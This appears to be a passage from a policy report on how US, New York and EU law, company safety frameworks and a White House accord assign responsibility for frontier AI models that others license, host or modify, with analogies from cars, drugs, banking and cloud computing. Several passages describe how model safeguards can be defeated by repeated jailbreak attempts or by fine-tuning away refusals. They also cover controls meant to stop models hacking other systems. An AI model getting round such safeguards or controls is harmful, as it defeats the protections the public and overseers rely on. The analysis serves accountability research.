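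California places heavier duties on a frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Two companies are affiliates if one controls the other or both have the same owner. If a technology giant buys all the shares of a startup that has trained a frontier model and has $40 million in revenue, the startup can count as a large developer because of its new owner's revenue, and would then need a safety framework.

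In a licence-and-hire deal, a large company hires a startup's engineers without acquiring control of the startup, so the startup still counts as small. It has to publish reports on new models and disclose incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework. The deal can therefore leave the startup with fewer legal duties than an acquisition would, even though it loses the people who would have carried them out.

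### A licensee that adds a little training

SB 53 is harder to apply to a licensee that trains the model further. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3×10^26 operations and a licensee adds 10^24, a third of one per cent of the original amount.

The altered model is a frontier model because the law counts the computing power used in both the original training run and any later fine-tuning, which totals 3.01×10^26 operations. It is less clear whether the licensee is a frontier developer.

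The licensee probably isn't a frontier developer. The definition refers to the computing power that "the person has used" to train the model, and the licensee itself used only a hundredth of the threshold. If another company's training counted as the licensee's own, that phrase would have almost no effect. A clinic that fine-tuned a frontier model for an afternoon would become a frontier developer and have to publish a report before offering the result to anyone else. The rule about adding up computing power is more likely meant to stop a developer from avoiding the law by splitting its own training into stages.

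One can also argue for the opposite answer. The definition of a frontier developer refers to the technical specifications for a frontier model, which include the original training run. The specifications also mention modifications to "a preceding foundation model" without requiring that the same company made the model and the modifications.

Suppose the developer trained a model with 6×10^25 operations and the licensee added 5×10^25. The total is 1.1×10^26, so the result is a frontier model, but neither company used 10^26 by itself. If only a company's own computing power counts, this frontier model has no frontier developer and nobody has to publish a report or disclose an incident, which legislators probably didn't intend.

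The more natural reading is still that each company counts only its own training, because the alternative would cover so many small businesses. California could close the gap by making a company responsible if its modification takes a model over the threshold. The licensee that added 5×10^25 operations would then have duties, but the clinic would not.

Under European rules, only the second licensee would become the provider. It would exceed the one-third threshold, which is 2×10^25 operations for a model trained with 6×10^25. The first would stay well below the larger model's threshold of 10^26 operations.

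### What happened to New York's transfer clause

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The original text placed duties on a "large developer", meaning a company that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing power for such models. If that developer transferred full intellectual property rights in the model, including the right to resell it, and kept none for itself, the recipient became the large developer. CounselStack reproduces this version.

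The clause covers any "person" that transfers a model, so it would have applied to a startup as well as a university. An earlier version of the bill, New York State Senate's *S. 6953-A*, has the same wording. The clause comes straight after an exemption for universities doing academic research, and Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* (2025) discusses it as part of that exemption. Legislators may well have worried about a university that trained a model and then sold it to a company.

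The clause would still have applied to very few deals. It wouldn't have covered a developer that rents out its model or licenses the weights, because the developer keeps its rights. The same is true of a non-exclusive licence like the one Google took from Character.AI. Even in an outright sale, the seller could have avoided the clause by keeping a small right, such as permission to go on using the model internally. A buyer of a whole company wouldn't have needed the clause, because the company it bought would still be the one that trained the model.

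The original text also covered some distilled models. If a company spent more than $5 million on computing to train a smaller model on a frontier model's outputs, the smaller model counted as the company's own frontier model. This could have affected models like Apple's, which learned from Gemini's outputs, although Apple would also have had to reach the $100 million total.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to change it, and she signed the changes on 27 March 2026. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repealed the original article and replaced it with one that follows California's definitions and has no transfer clause or rule on distillation. The original text was due to take effect on 19 March, so the transfer clause was nominally law for eight days. The replacement, published as New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education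 (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The changes weakened the act in other ways too. The original prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The new version mainly requires developers to publish and follow their own safety rules and to report incidents, and it caps those penalties at $1 million and $3 million.

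Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* sets out one remaining duty connected with transfers. A large frontier developer must file a statement with the state giving its names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and must renew it whenever ownership of a frontier model changes. The state may learn about a sale this way, but the buyer doesn't become a frontier developer by owning the model. If the buyer has never trained a frontier model, the duties stay with the seller, which may no longer have the weights or the staff.

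The penalty for missing statements is worded more broadly than the duty to file them. It applies to "any person" that develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without the required filing, and the act doesn't define "large frontier model". Despite this wording, the penalty probably doesn't apply to hosts, because the same section requires a filing only from large frontier developers.

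The act also lets a large frontier developer argue that someone else was responsible for a catastrophe. It could blame a licensee that removed the developer's filters, even though the licensee had no duties under the act.

### The same deals under both tests

The table covers cases where the original model is powerful enough for all three laws to apply and its developer has placed it on the EU market.

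| Situation | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| An app company rents the model through an interface | Developer for the model, app company for the app | Developer |
| A licensee runs the weights and sells a product under its own brand | Developer for the model, licensee for the product | Developer |
| A platform only hosts the model | Developer | Developer |
| A licensee fine-tunes the model lightly and sells a product | Developer for the model, licensee for the product | Developer for the original, probably nobody for the changes |
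| A licensee adds more than a third of the original training | Licensee for the altered model | Licensee if it used more than 10^26 operations itself; otherwise probably nobody for the changes |
| A startup licenses its model to a buyer and loses its staff | Startup | Startup |

The European test makes more companies responsible. A regulator with questions about My AI can ask Snap as well as Google, and Snap is the one that knows how teenagers use the app. The documents from Google should help Snap answer. The practical effect is limited, though, because a system's provider has few duties unless the system is high-risk.

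The American test is harder to avoid through contracts and branding, because a developer remains a frontier developer even when other companies put their names on its model. That makes sense for the dangers these laws address, since the developer is usually best placed to find out before release whether a model can help someone make a weapon. The test works less well once a licensee runs the weights, because the licensee can then monitor the model and switch it off but has no duties under these laws.

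### Would the FRONTIER Act change the test?

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would bring much of the two state laws into federal law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Its sponsors took it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

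The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the basic test, under which a frontier developer is an entity that has trained a frontier model or begun to. Deploying still means making the model available to others. A company that only licenses or hosts a model would have no duties as a frontier developer.

The bill would make it less certain whether the licensee that adds 10^24 operations qualifies. It leaves out the words about the computing power that "the person has used". Its test is whether the entity trained a frontier model using enough computing power, and the count again includes the original run. A regulator could more easily argue that the licensee qualifies, but would still have to explain why a small amount of fine-tuning counts as training a frontier model.

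The bill would have clearer effects on the developer. It treats a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as releasing the weights, as a substantial modification if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer that had only rented out its model would therefore have to publish a new report if it released the weights. Licensing the weights to a single partner might count as well. The Commerce Department would have to write more detailed criteria within 180 days of the bill becoming law. If a deployment was confidential for security reasons, the developer could send its report to the department and delay publication, which would suit a model like Claude Gov.

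The bill could also reach more of the startups that lose their staff in licence-and-hire deals. It would count a frontier developer as large if, over the previous three years, it and its affiliates had taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Because the calculation includes earlier spending, such a startup could remain covered for some time after its engineers left. It would need a yearly independent audit of whether it was following its safety framework. The auditor would also have to check whether the company had given senior staff the responsibility and power to carry out the framework, which a company that had just lost most of its experts might struggle to show.

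The bill has no transfer clause. As in New York, a large developer would have to update its registration when ownership of a frontier model changed, but the new owner wouldn't take over the developer's duties.

In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pressing for a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September. After the Hugging Face hack, he also wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). As of 17 September, no AI bill approved by a committee over the summer had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If the FRONTIER Act hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

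## Do companies' own safety frameworks cover models that others run?

Meta's safety framework partly covers models that others run. Meta has committed to testing, before it releases a model's weights, what other people could do by training the model further. But it doesn't promise to monitor the model once another company is running it, and its framework has no rules for selling a model that another company trained.

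A frontier safety framework is a company's published rules for testing its most capable models for severe risks and for acting on the results. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, which makes the Grok models. Apple wasn't among them. Anthropic (2026) introduced the third version of its framework in February and described it as "voluntary", but California's SB 53 now requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework and fines them for breaking it. Gaps in a framework therefore matter legally too, because a company can't be fined for breaking a commitment its framework doesn't contain.

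These frameworks deal with catastrophes. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (version 2, 7 April 2026) covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI. It includes a danger only if the danger is plausible, catastrophic, impossible without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or irreversible. A companion app that gives a suicidal girl dangerous advice falls outside the framework, no matter who runs the model. Meta handles such harms through other processes.

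### Five questions for Meta

Meta is a useful test case because it builds models into its own apps and publishes weights for others to run. Whether its safety framework applies to the models others run depends largely on how Meta defines the models it covers.

| Question | Answer | Meta's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Does the framework apply to models trained by others that Meta hosts or sells? | Silent, though the definition suggests not | A covered model is one "that we are developing for deployment" |
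| Does it apply to Meta's own models when a licensee runs them? | Yes before release; silent on monitoring the licensee | Deployment includes release to "vetted and trustworthy external parties" |
| Must a partner's platform match Meta's safeguards? | Silent | Meta offers "guidance to model deployers" |
| Does a licensee's fine-tuning trigger new tests? | Silent, but Meta tests the effects of fine-tuning in advance | "domain-specific capability training" before releasing weights |
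| What happens to models gained by acquisition or licence? | Silent; probably covered if Meta develops them further | "new or substantially modified" models |

Meta tests other companies' models only for comparison, measuring a group of similar models alongside its own to see what risks to expect. If it built a shopping assistant on a model licensed from a competitor, Meta's safety framework wouldn't clearly require it to check whether that model could help someone make a weapon.

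A model that Meta acquired would be a harder case. Suppose Meta bought a startup that had just finished training a very capable model. If Meta trained the model further for its own apps, it would be developing a substantially modified model, and the framework would apply. If Meta sold the model unchanged, it would not be developing it in the ordinary sense. Meta could still choose to apply its rules, since one of its two criteria concerns what a model can do, regardless of who trained it.

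In Meta's framework, the rule on modifications comes closest to addressing a licensee's fine-tuning. A model with minor fine-tuning keeps the original's risk rating and must have protections at least equivalent to the original's. Meta doesn't specify whose fine-tuning it means, but it publishes a new report only for its own releases, so the rule most naturally covers Meta's own changes.

Meta rates a model before adding any safeguards, so keeping the same rating after minor changes is reasonable as far as the model's abilities go. Assuming that the safeguards have survived is riskier, given how much harmless fine-tuning weakened them in the Canadian experiments.

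These are Meta's answers, and a company that only rents out its models may need quite different rules.

### How Meta tests for what a licensee might do

Meta plans its tests around how it intends to release a model. If the model will run only on Meta's computers, testers imitate attackers who try to trick it through messages. If Meta is considering publishing the weights, or letting customers fine-tune the model through an interface, testers also imitate attackers who can train it further. Meta then trains the model in a dangerous subject to estimate the most anyone could get out of it. Meta may also train a version that never refuses.

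It isn't entirely clear whether Meta's fine-tuning tests apply to a private licence. If a bank runs a copy of the weights on its own machines, the arrangement best fits what Meta calls a limited deployment, meaning release to a small number of vetted outsiders. The tests apply when Meta is "considering releasing a model's weights". That probably includes giving them to the bank, but Meta elsewhere says it releases weights for open research and development.

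Meta's cybersecurity tests show why the type of release matters. Meta gives the model simple hacking puzzles, such as breaking into a single vulnerable machine, and measures how likely it is to solve one within ten attempts. If that likelihood is below 75% in every category, Meta rates the model as moderate risk or lower. Otherwise, the model is provisionally high-risk, and Meta won't deploy it until it has completed harder tests.

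Suppose, for simplicity, that attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^10. A model that succeeds in 10% of single attempts solves about 65% of the puzzles and passes. If fine-tuning raised its success rate to 15%, it would solve about 80% and fail. A licensee could therefore make a passing model fail with a fairly small improvement.

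If Meta's own fine-tuning had already produced that improvement, the model would have failed before the licensee ever received it.

### When testing before release is enough

Developers can answer the criticism by pointing out that every later user gets the same weights. They can argue that if they have tested those weights thoroughly, the testing covers licensees too, so licensees don't need to repeat it.

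Testing before release works well when it shows that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If Meta's engineers train a model on biology and still can't get useful help with a weapon, an app company that fine-tunes it on customer-service conversations is very unlikely to give it that ability. The app company doesn't need a biological weapons expert to monitor its traffic. Testing before release also protects people from licensees who would never have agreed to monitoring.

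But the result depends on how well Meta brings out the model's abilities. A government laboratory with secret data might train the model more effectively. Other people will also build better tools around it after its release. Meta tries to account for the tools that exist when it runs the tests, but it says only that it "may choose to reevaluate certain models" when it revises its framework. A company that downloaded the weights two years ago could be using them with software that no tester had seen.

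Testing before release is much less reassuring when a model has the dangerous ability and only its safeguards limit its use. For example, Meta might accept a high-risk model that refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time on a set of questions about biological weapons, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical tricks to get around its safeguards. Meta may set a higher standard if the model's abilities or planned deployment increase the risk.

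A model that only just met the lower figure would give an unsafe answer 60% of the time when someone tried to trick it. Someone who made three independent attempts would have about a 94% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. On Meta's own service, staff might notice the attempts and ban the account, but someone with a copy of the weights can keep trying indefinitely or remove the refusals by fine-tuning.

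For a model with dangerous abilities, a test result therefore holds only for the kind of release that Meta tested. Meta partly accepts this, because it says it would update its published report on a model that moved from closed to open release.

### When the developer can't see the model

A developer that tests carefully before release can still lose the ability to check what happens afterwards. Meta promises to monitor for malicious hacking and failed safeguards "across our products", which doesn't include a licensee's product.

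Meta's incident programme takes in information from outside the company, and Meta would update its report on a model that was involved in a major incident. But its framework doesn't require licensees to tell Meta about such incidents.

Anthropic faces a similar difficulty with Claude Gov because it can't read the prompts once the Pentagon is running the model. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July provides for risk reports and outside review of them. A reviewer could ask how the Pentagon uses Claude, but Anthropic has no records of those conversations to show.

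### When the licensee has no framework

Most licensees aren't among the twelve companies with a framework. Lacking one may not matter much for a small company that rents its model, since the developer still runs the filters and can cut off a dangerous user. Requiring every company with a companion app to employ experts in cyberwarfare would be wasteful.

The need is greater when a licensee has the weights and changes what the model can do. Suppose a biotechnology company licenses a general model and trains it on years of unpublished research into viruses. The developer's tests might have missed what the new model can do, because the developer never had that data. Only the biotechnology company can test the result, and it may never have thought of itself as an AI developer.

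Meta's definition would work quite well for such a company, because it covers a model that a company has "substantially modified" and doesn't require the company to have trained the original. If the biotechnology company adopted the same definition, it would have to decide whether its model was capable enough to count and then test it. But nobody requires it to adopt any such definition unless it uses enough computing power to become a frontier developer itself.

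Apple is a much larger example. It trained models on Gemini's outputs, and Google's tests of Gemini don't cover those models. SB 53 would require Apple to publish a safety framework if it trained a model with enough computing power to reach the law's threshold. Below that threshold, Apple can decide whether to test for catastrophic risks and whether to tell anyone the results.

Cursor built Composer 2 on a Kimi model that Moonshot AI had trained. Neither company was among the twelve that had published a safety framework, so Cursor's customers had no published rules from either one to hold Composer 2 to. The lack of a framework doesn't show that the model was dangerous or that neither company tested it.

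### When the host sells someone else's model

In May 2025 Microsoft began selling xAI's Grok 3 through its Azure cloud platform and running the model on its own computers. Both companies have safety frameworks, but together these may not cover everything. If a host's framework covered only models the host had developed, as Meta's does, it would leave Grok out. The developer's framework would still cover the tests before release, but the host would now control the filters and monitoring.

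Microsoft added safeguards by putting Grok behind its platform's standard content filters, which screen for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. A business that gets Grok from Microsoft can therefore have protections that xAI doesn't supply. This is an advantage of buying through a large cloud platform, and it suggests that a model doesn't always become less safe when it leaves its developer.

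But these filters don't address most of the dangers that frontier safety frameworks cover. A filter that catches racist abuse could easily miss a technical question about growing a pathogen, because the question isn't hateful or violent. Microsoft could make Grok much more suitable for office use without making it any harder to misuse for a biological attack.

Microsoft and other hosts can reasonably object that they can't repeat every developer's work. A large platform may offer thousands of models, most of them too weak to cause a catastrophe, and a host shouldn't need to rerun every test even for the few that are strong enough. But a developer's test results are little use to a host that doesn't know which safeguards they assumed. If xAI found that a Grok model was safe only with a certain filter in place, the host would need to run that filter or an equally good one.

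### What an 18% score measures

The most detailed comparison of these frameworks comes from the research organisation SaferAI. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve documents against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each score comes with supporting quotations and suggestions for improvement.

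The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. A company that copied the best of the twelve companies' practices on each criterion would have scored 54%.

| Area | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
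| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, as it draws on methods that aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that they measured written commitments, which may differ from what a company does. An 18% score therefore doesn't show how much of the necessary safety work a company does.

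None of the study's main findings concerns models that other companies license or host. They deal with problems such as vague limits on acceptable risk, weak plans for a loss of control, and the discretion companies keep over important decisions. Stelling and colleagues suggest that deployers could use the scores to understand risks they might inherit from a developer. Deployers should do so carefully, because the study's examples of measures against misuse are fine-tuning, filters and monitoring, and a copy of the weights doesn't include the last two. A developer could deserve a high score for its monitoring even if its licensees do none.

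Meta's score is also out of date, because Meta rewrote its framework four months later. The old version required Meta to stop developing a model at the highest level of risk and not to release one at the next level down. Under the new version, Meta can go ahead in both cases if it shows that safeguards have reduced the risk enough, which makes it more important to know who will run the safeguards. But the new rules should cover more models, because they apply to those that would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, while the old ones mostly required that a model "uniquely enable" one. Meta also now names the executives responsible for these decisions. The study found that most companies had no dedicated executive for risk.

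### Europe's Code of Practice

The EU gives developers a reason to pay attention to companies further down the supply chain. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code's safety and security chapter, which is meant for developers of models that pose systemic risk, a developer that signs must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria, as Stelling and colleagues explain.

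The same chapter calls for developers to make it easier for companies that use or modify their models to report serious incidents. This would help with Meta's problem when a licensee runs its weights. If the biotechnology company discovered that its altered model had helped someone make a toxin, it would at least know whom to tell.

But the code doesn't bind the biotechnology company. It could keep the discovery to itself unless its contract or another law required a report. It would take on the developers' duties only if its changes to the model made it the provider.

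Also, not every developer has signed the full code. Meta announced in July 2025 that it wouldn't sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Developers that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act and show their compliance in some other way.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers to artificial intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) summarises press reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the accord and circulated a draft.

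The accord asks companies "training and deploying frontier models" to set up four layers of control, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports:

- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
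- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

These commitments address a weakness in many frameworks, since seven of the twelve in the SaferAI study scored zero on internal audit. An auditor who finds that a company can't monitor its licensees could also tell the board, which might then change the terms of future licences.

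The accord binds only the six companies that signed it, not their licensees, so it doesn't require Snap to hire an auditor for My AI. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest hosts of other companies' models, didn't sign either, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the chief executives agreed the text. When Microsoft sells Grok through its cloud, the accord applies to the company that trained the model but not to Microsoft, which runs it.

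The signatories' promises are less clear about models that others run. Anthropic agreed to monitor its models during deployment, but it can't monitor Claude Gov at the Pentagon. Either the promise covers only models that a company runs itself, or Anthropic has agreed to something it can't do under its present arrangements. An auditor would have to choose between these readings before judging whether Anthropic's controls were working.

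It is similarly unclear whether the accord covers Cursor, which SpaceX acquired in August, six weeks before the signing. Cursor's Composer 2.5 is built on Kimi, a model from Moonshot, a Chinese company that is not part of the accord. Mascellino lists Elon Musk as signing for xAI, while Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists SpaceX itself. If the promise covers all of SpaceX, it could apply to Composer 2.5. If it covers only xAI, Cursor's models are outside it, even though they have the same owner as Grok.

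The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Its text includes the suggestion that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Without concrete rules, it is hard to assess what developers and deployers are liable for, as Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

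The accord had no timetable either until early December, when the companies agreed dates with a government task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. One of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards in place and aim to have held a board committee meeting.

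Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. The companies could still use the January standards to decide how far their controls extend, including whether a licensee must report incidents and what a host must know before running their models.

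## How do other industries divide responsibility for parts and licensed products?

Carmakers, drug companies and banks rely on other companies' work, and their regulators have had decades to decide who is responsible for it. In general, the company that supplies the public stays responsible for what its suppliers do. In cloud computing, the provider and the customer each secure part of the system, and many customers are unsure which part is theirs. AI companies could borrow several of these rules, especially those on reporting faults. But a licensee can change a model far more easily than a carmaker can change an airbag, so rules that rely on testing a part once don't work well for AI models.

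### Takata's airbags

An airbag inflator burns propellant to fill the bag in a crash. The Japanese supplier Takata used ammonium nitrate, which can break down over years of heat and humidity and then burn too fast, bursting the inflator and spraying metal shards at the people in the car. By October 2016, the defect had been linked to 11 deaths and more than 100 injuries in the United States, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics.

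The recalls eventually involved 19 carmakers and about 67 million airbags. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration calls them the largest and most complex vehicle recalls in US history.

US law treats a defect in an original part as a defect in the car, so each carmaker has to notify owners and offer a free repair. A supplier whose part is in several companies' cars must also report the defect to NHTSA, the car safety regulator, which can order a recall if the companies don't start one.

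NHTSA opened a formal investigation in June 2014, but Takata didn't acknowledge the defect until the following May. It did so at the government's insistence, according to *U.S Department of Transportation Announces Steps to Address Takata Air Bag Defects* (2015). It also signed a consent order, a binding settlement with the regulator. According to *DOT expands Takata air bag recall* (ISHN, 2016), an amended order a year later required Takata to declare, in stages, another 35 to 40 million inflators defective. Those declarations supported the carmakers' own recalls.

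This division relied on Takata knowing which inflators contained the dangerous propellant and the carmakers knowing which cars they had put those inflators in. When repairs lagged, NHTSA pressed the carmakers, rather than Takata, to publish their plans and find better ways to reach owners.

By October 2016 the companies had repaired 11.4 million of the 28.8 million airbags then under recall, or about 40%. By January 2021 they had repaired or otherwise accounted for about 50 million of 67 million, according to NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2021). That left about 17 million, more than six years after the investigation began. Thirteen carmakers had completed at least 70% of their repairs, but only one had passed 90%.

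Takata filed for bankruptcy in June 2017. Earlier that year it had pleaded guilty to fraud over false test data and agreed to pay $850 million to carmakers, $125 million to injured people and a $25 million fine. The company that bought most of its business did not buy the operations that made the ammonium nitrate inflators.

The recalls continued because the duty to repair customers' cars also lay with the carmakers, which were still in business. Injured people fared worse. They could claim from Takata only through funds of limited size, though many could also claim against a carmaker.

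### Medicines made under contract

In the EU, a company needs a regulator's permission, called a marketing authorisation, to sell a medicine. The authorisation holder can pay a contract manufacturer to make the medicine but remains responsible for it. The manufacturer needs its own licence, must accept inspections and must tell both the regulator and the holder about any fault that could lead to a recall. A written agreement sets out each company's other duties.

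The company that holds a medicine's marketing authorisation normally organises a recall, and national authorities in the EU can take a medicine off the market. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has traditionally had to ask companies to recall most drugs. If a contract manufacturer fails, the authorisation holder has to find another one and get the regulator's approval for the change, which can cause shortages.

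The holder of a brand-name drug's approval also has continuing duties under US law, as the California Supreme Court described in *T.H. v. Novartis Pharmaceuticals Corporation* (2017). The holder must promptly review reports of side effects from any source. It must add a warning as soon as there is reasonable evidence linking the drug to a serious hazard, even without proof that the drug causes it. It may also have to warn about a use the FDA hasn't approved if doctors commonly prescribe the drug for it.

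Under a similar rule for AI, a model's common use would matter as much as its intended use. The rule would cover a developer that says its general model isn't meant for medical advice but knows that many companies build health assistants on it.

### A lawsuit over someone else's drug

Novartis sold terbutaline, an asthma drug, under the brand name Brethine. Doctors also prescribed terbutaline to stop premature labour. By 2001 this use accounted for nearly half of all terbutaline prescriptions, although no manufacturer had sought FDA approval for it. Novartis transferred its rights to another company that December.

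In 2007 a pregnant woman took generic terbutaline made by two companies other than Novartis. Her twins were later diagnosed with autism, and they sued Novartis. They argued that studies since the 1980s had suggested the drug could harm the fetal brain, and that Novartis should have added a warning before it sold the rights to the drug.

Novartis hadn't made the drug the woman took and hadn't owned Brethine, the brand-name version, for almost six years. But generic manufacturers must copy the brand-name label, and federal law shields them from state lawsuits over inadequate warnings. Only the brand-name company can strengthen the warning without first asking the FDA. The court therefore held that the brand-name company also owes a duty of care to people who take generic copies.

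The court also held that selling the drug did not automatically end Novartis's liability for its own earlier negligence. The twins argued that the new owner could be expected to leave the label unchanged, because a warning would have threatened nearly half of the drug's sales. The judges were unanimous about the duty to generic users but split four to three on liability after the sale, according to Bradley Arant Boult Cummings' *California Supreme Court Recognizes “Innovator Liability”*.

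The dissent warned of "liability in perpetuity", as Citeline's *Brand-Name Drug Makers' Duty To Warn Extends After Product Sale* reports. The objection is serious because a company that has sold a drug can no longer correct the label. However, the ruling covers only what the company did wrong while it still controlled the label, and a claimant must show that the old omission caused the injury. That becomes harder the longer a new owner has had to fix the label. The rule also gives a company a reason to deal with known dangers before a sale rather than leave them to the buyer.

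The court decided only that the twins could bring their claims, and it assumed their allegations were true. Nearly every other court that had considered such theories had rejected them, according to FDLI's *T.H. v. Novartis Pharmaceuticals Corp* (2018).

Unlike successor liability, which makes the buyer responsible, the ruling keeps the seller responsible. If a startup knew that its companion model encouraged self-harm, hid this and sold the model, a user injured two years later might cite *T.H.* against the startup. An important weakness of the comparison is that a generic manufacturer has to copy the label, whereas a licensee doesn't have to copy a developer's model or its documentation and can add its own warnings.

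The court also discussed a 1969 case that may be closer to AI. A magazine had given its seal of approval to a pair of shoes that allegedly injured a buyer. A California court let her sue the publisher for negligent misrepresentation, but not under strict liability. An AI developer or outside tester that carelessly declared a model safe for children could face a similar claim, even if another company sold the toy that used the model.

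### Banks and their vendors

Banks outsource much of their technology, and some license AI models. In June 2023 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the OCC, which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on how banks should manage their vendors. A bank that hires a vendor remains responsible for obeying the law and operating safely. Regulators review how the bank manages its vendors and can also examine the work vendors do for it.

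The guidance covers the whole relationship, from choosing a vendor to leaving one. Among other things, it advises banks to consider contract terms that:

- require the vendor to report security breaches, compliance failures and other events that put customers at significant risk;
- require notice of mergers, new subcontractors and changes in key staff;
- let the bank audit the vendor and its subcontractors, and demand that they fix problems;
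- say who handles customers' complaints, and make sure the bank hears about them;
- keep any limit on liability in proportion to what the bank could lose;
- let the bank leave without penalty if its regulator tells it to.

A bank may also arrange escrow for important software, so that it can get the source code if the vendor becomes insolvent. The bank should plan how to move the work to another vendor or do it itself, including how long that would take and what would happen to its data.

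Several of these terms would fill gaps in AI developers' standard contracts, such as the lack of a duty to warn customers about dangerous faults. If a startup had to give notice of changes in key staff, its customers would also learn when a larger company was about to hire its engineers.

But a bank that asks for these terms may not get them. PYMNTS's *Community Banks’ Biggest Third-Party Risk Is the Vendor They Can’t Replace* (2026) argues that an exit strategy means little to a small bank that can't leave the company running its main systems. Campbell's *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (2026) reports that, according to regulators, such vendors sometimes give banks little transparency. A small app company that depends on one developer's model is in a similar position.

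The 2023 guidance suggests that banks could negotiate as a group. Alternatively, one organisation could check a vendor on behalf of many customers. The FDIC has held early discussions with trade groups about a body that would certify technology vendors that pass voluntary checks (Lucy (2026), in *Planned FDIC standards for tech vendors may help small banks*).

In September 2026, the regulators proposed replacing the guidance. The new version would keep banks liable for what vendors do on their behalf, but drop the detailed lists of factors to consider in contracts and monitoring. Examiners would also defer more to a bank's reasonable judgement about risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Comments are due by 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party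 Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The 2023 version stays in place until the regulators finish the new one. Neither version is binding, but regulators can still act against a bank for operating unsafely if it ignores a serious vendor problem.

### Who secures the cloud?

Cloud companies divide security with their customers under what they call the shared responsibility model. The provider protects its buildings, machines and basic software, while the customer looks after its own data, user accounts and settings. The division depends on the service. A company that rents a bare virtual machine has to update the operating system itself, but a company that subscribes to finished email software does not.

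Customers sometimes fail to do their part. In 2019 a hacker copied data on about 100 million Americans from Capital One, a bank that kept the data on Amazon's cloud. She got in through a firewall the bank had misconfigured. The next year the OCC fined the bank $80 million for failing to assess the risks properly before moving to the cloud. Capital One may have understood the division of duties and made a mistake, but the case shows that a regulator will hold a bank responsible for its part.

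Confusion about the shared responsibility model seems to be common. In a 2020 survey by Oracle and KPMG, only 8% of security executives said they fully understood it. Both companies sell cloud products or advice, so they may have an interest in reporting confusion, and executives who don't fully understand the model may still secure their data well. Still, dividing duties offers little protection if most of the people responsible are unsure which duties are theirs.

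ShanShan Pa, writing for ISACA, a professional association for technology auditors, proposes dividing responsibility for AI in the same way. Pa compares the developer to a car manufacturer, the platform to a dealership and the user to a driver. In this scheme, the developer builds and tests the model, and the platform filters content, monitors use and passes the developer's rules on to customers. Users check the output and are responsible for how they use it.

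That works for an accountant who can check a chatbot's figures, but it works badly for a fifteen-year-old girl who confides in a companion app, since she can't be expected to judge whether its advice is safe. A driver also has a licence and has learned the rules of the road.

The table compares the four industries. The columns on cars and banking describe US practice.

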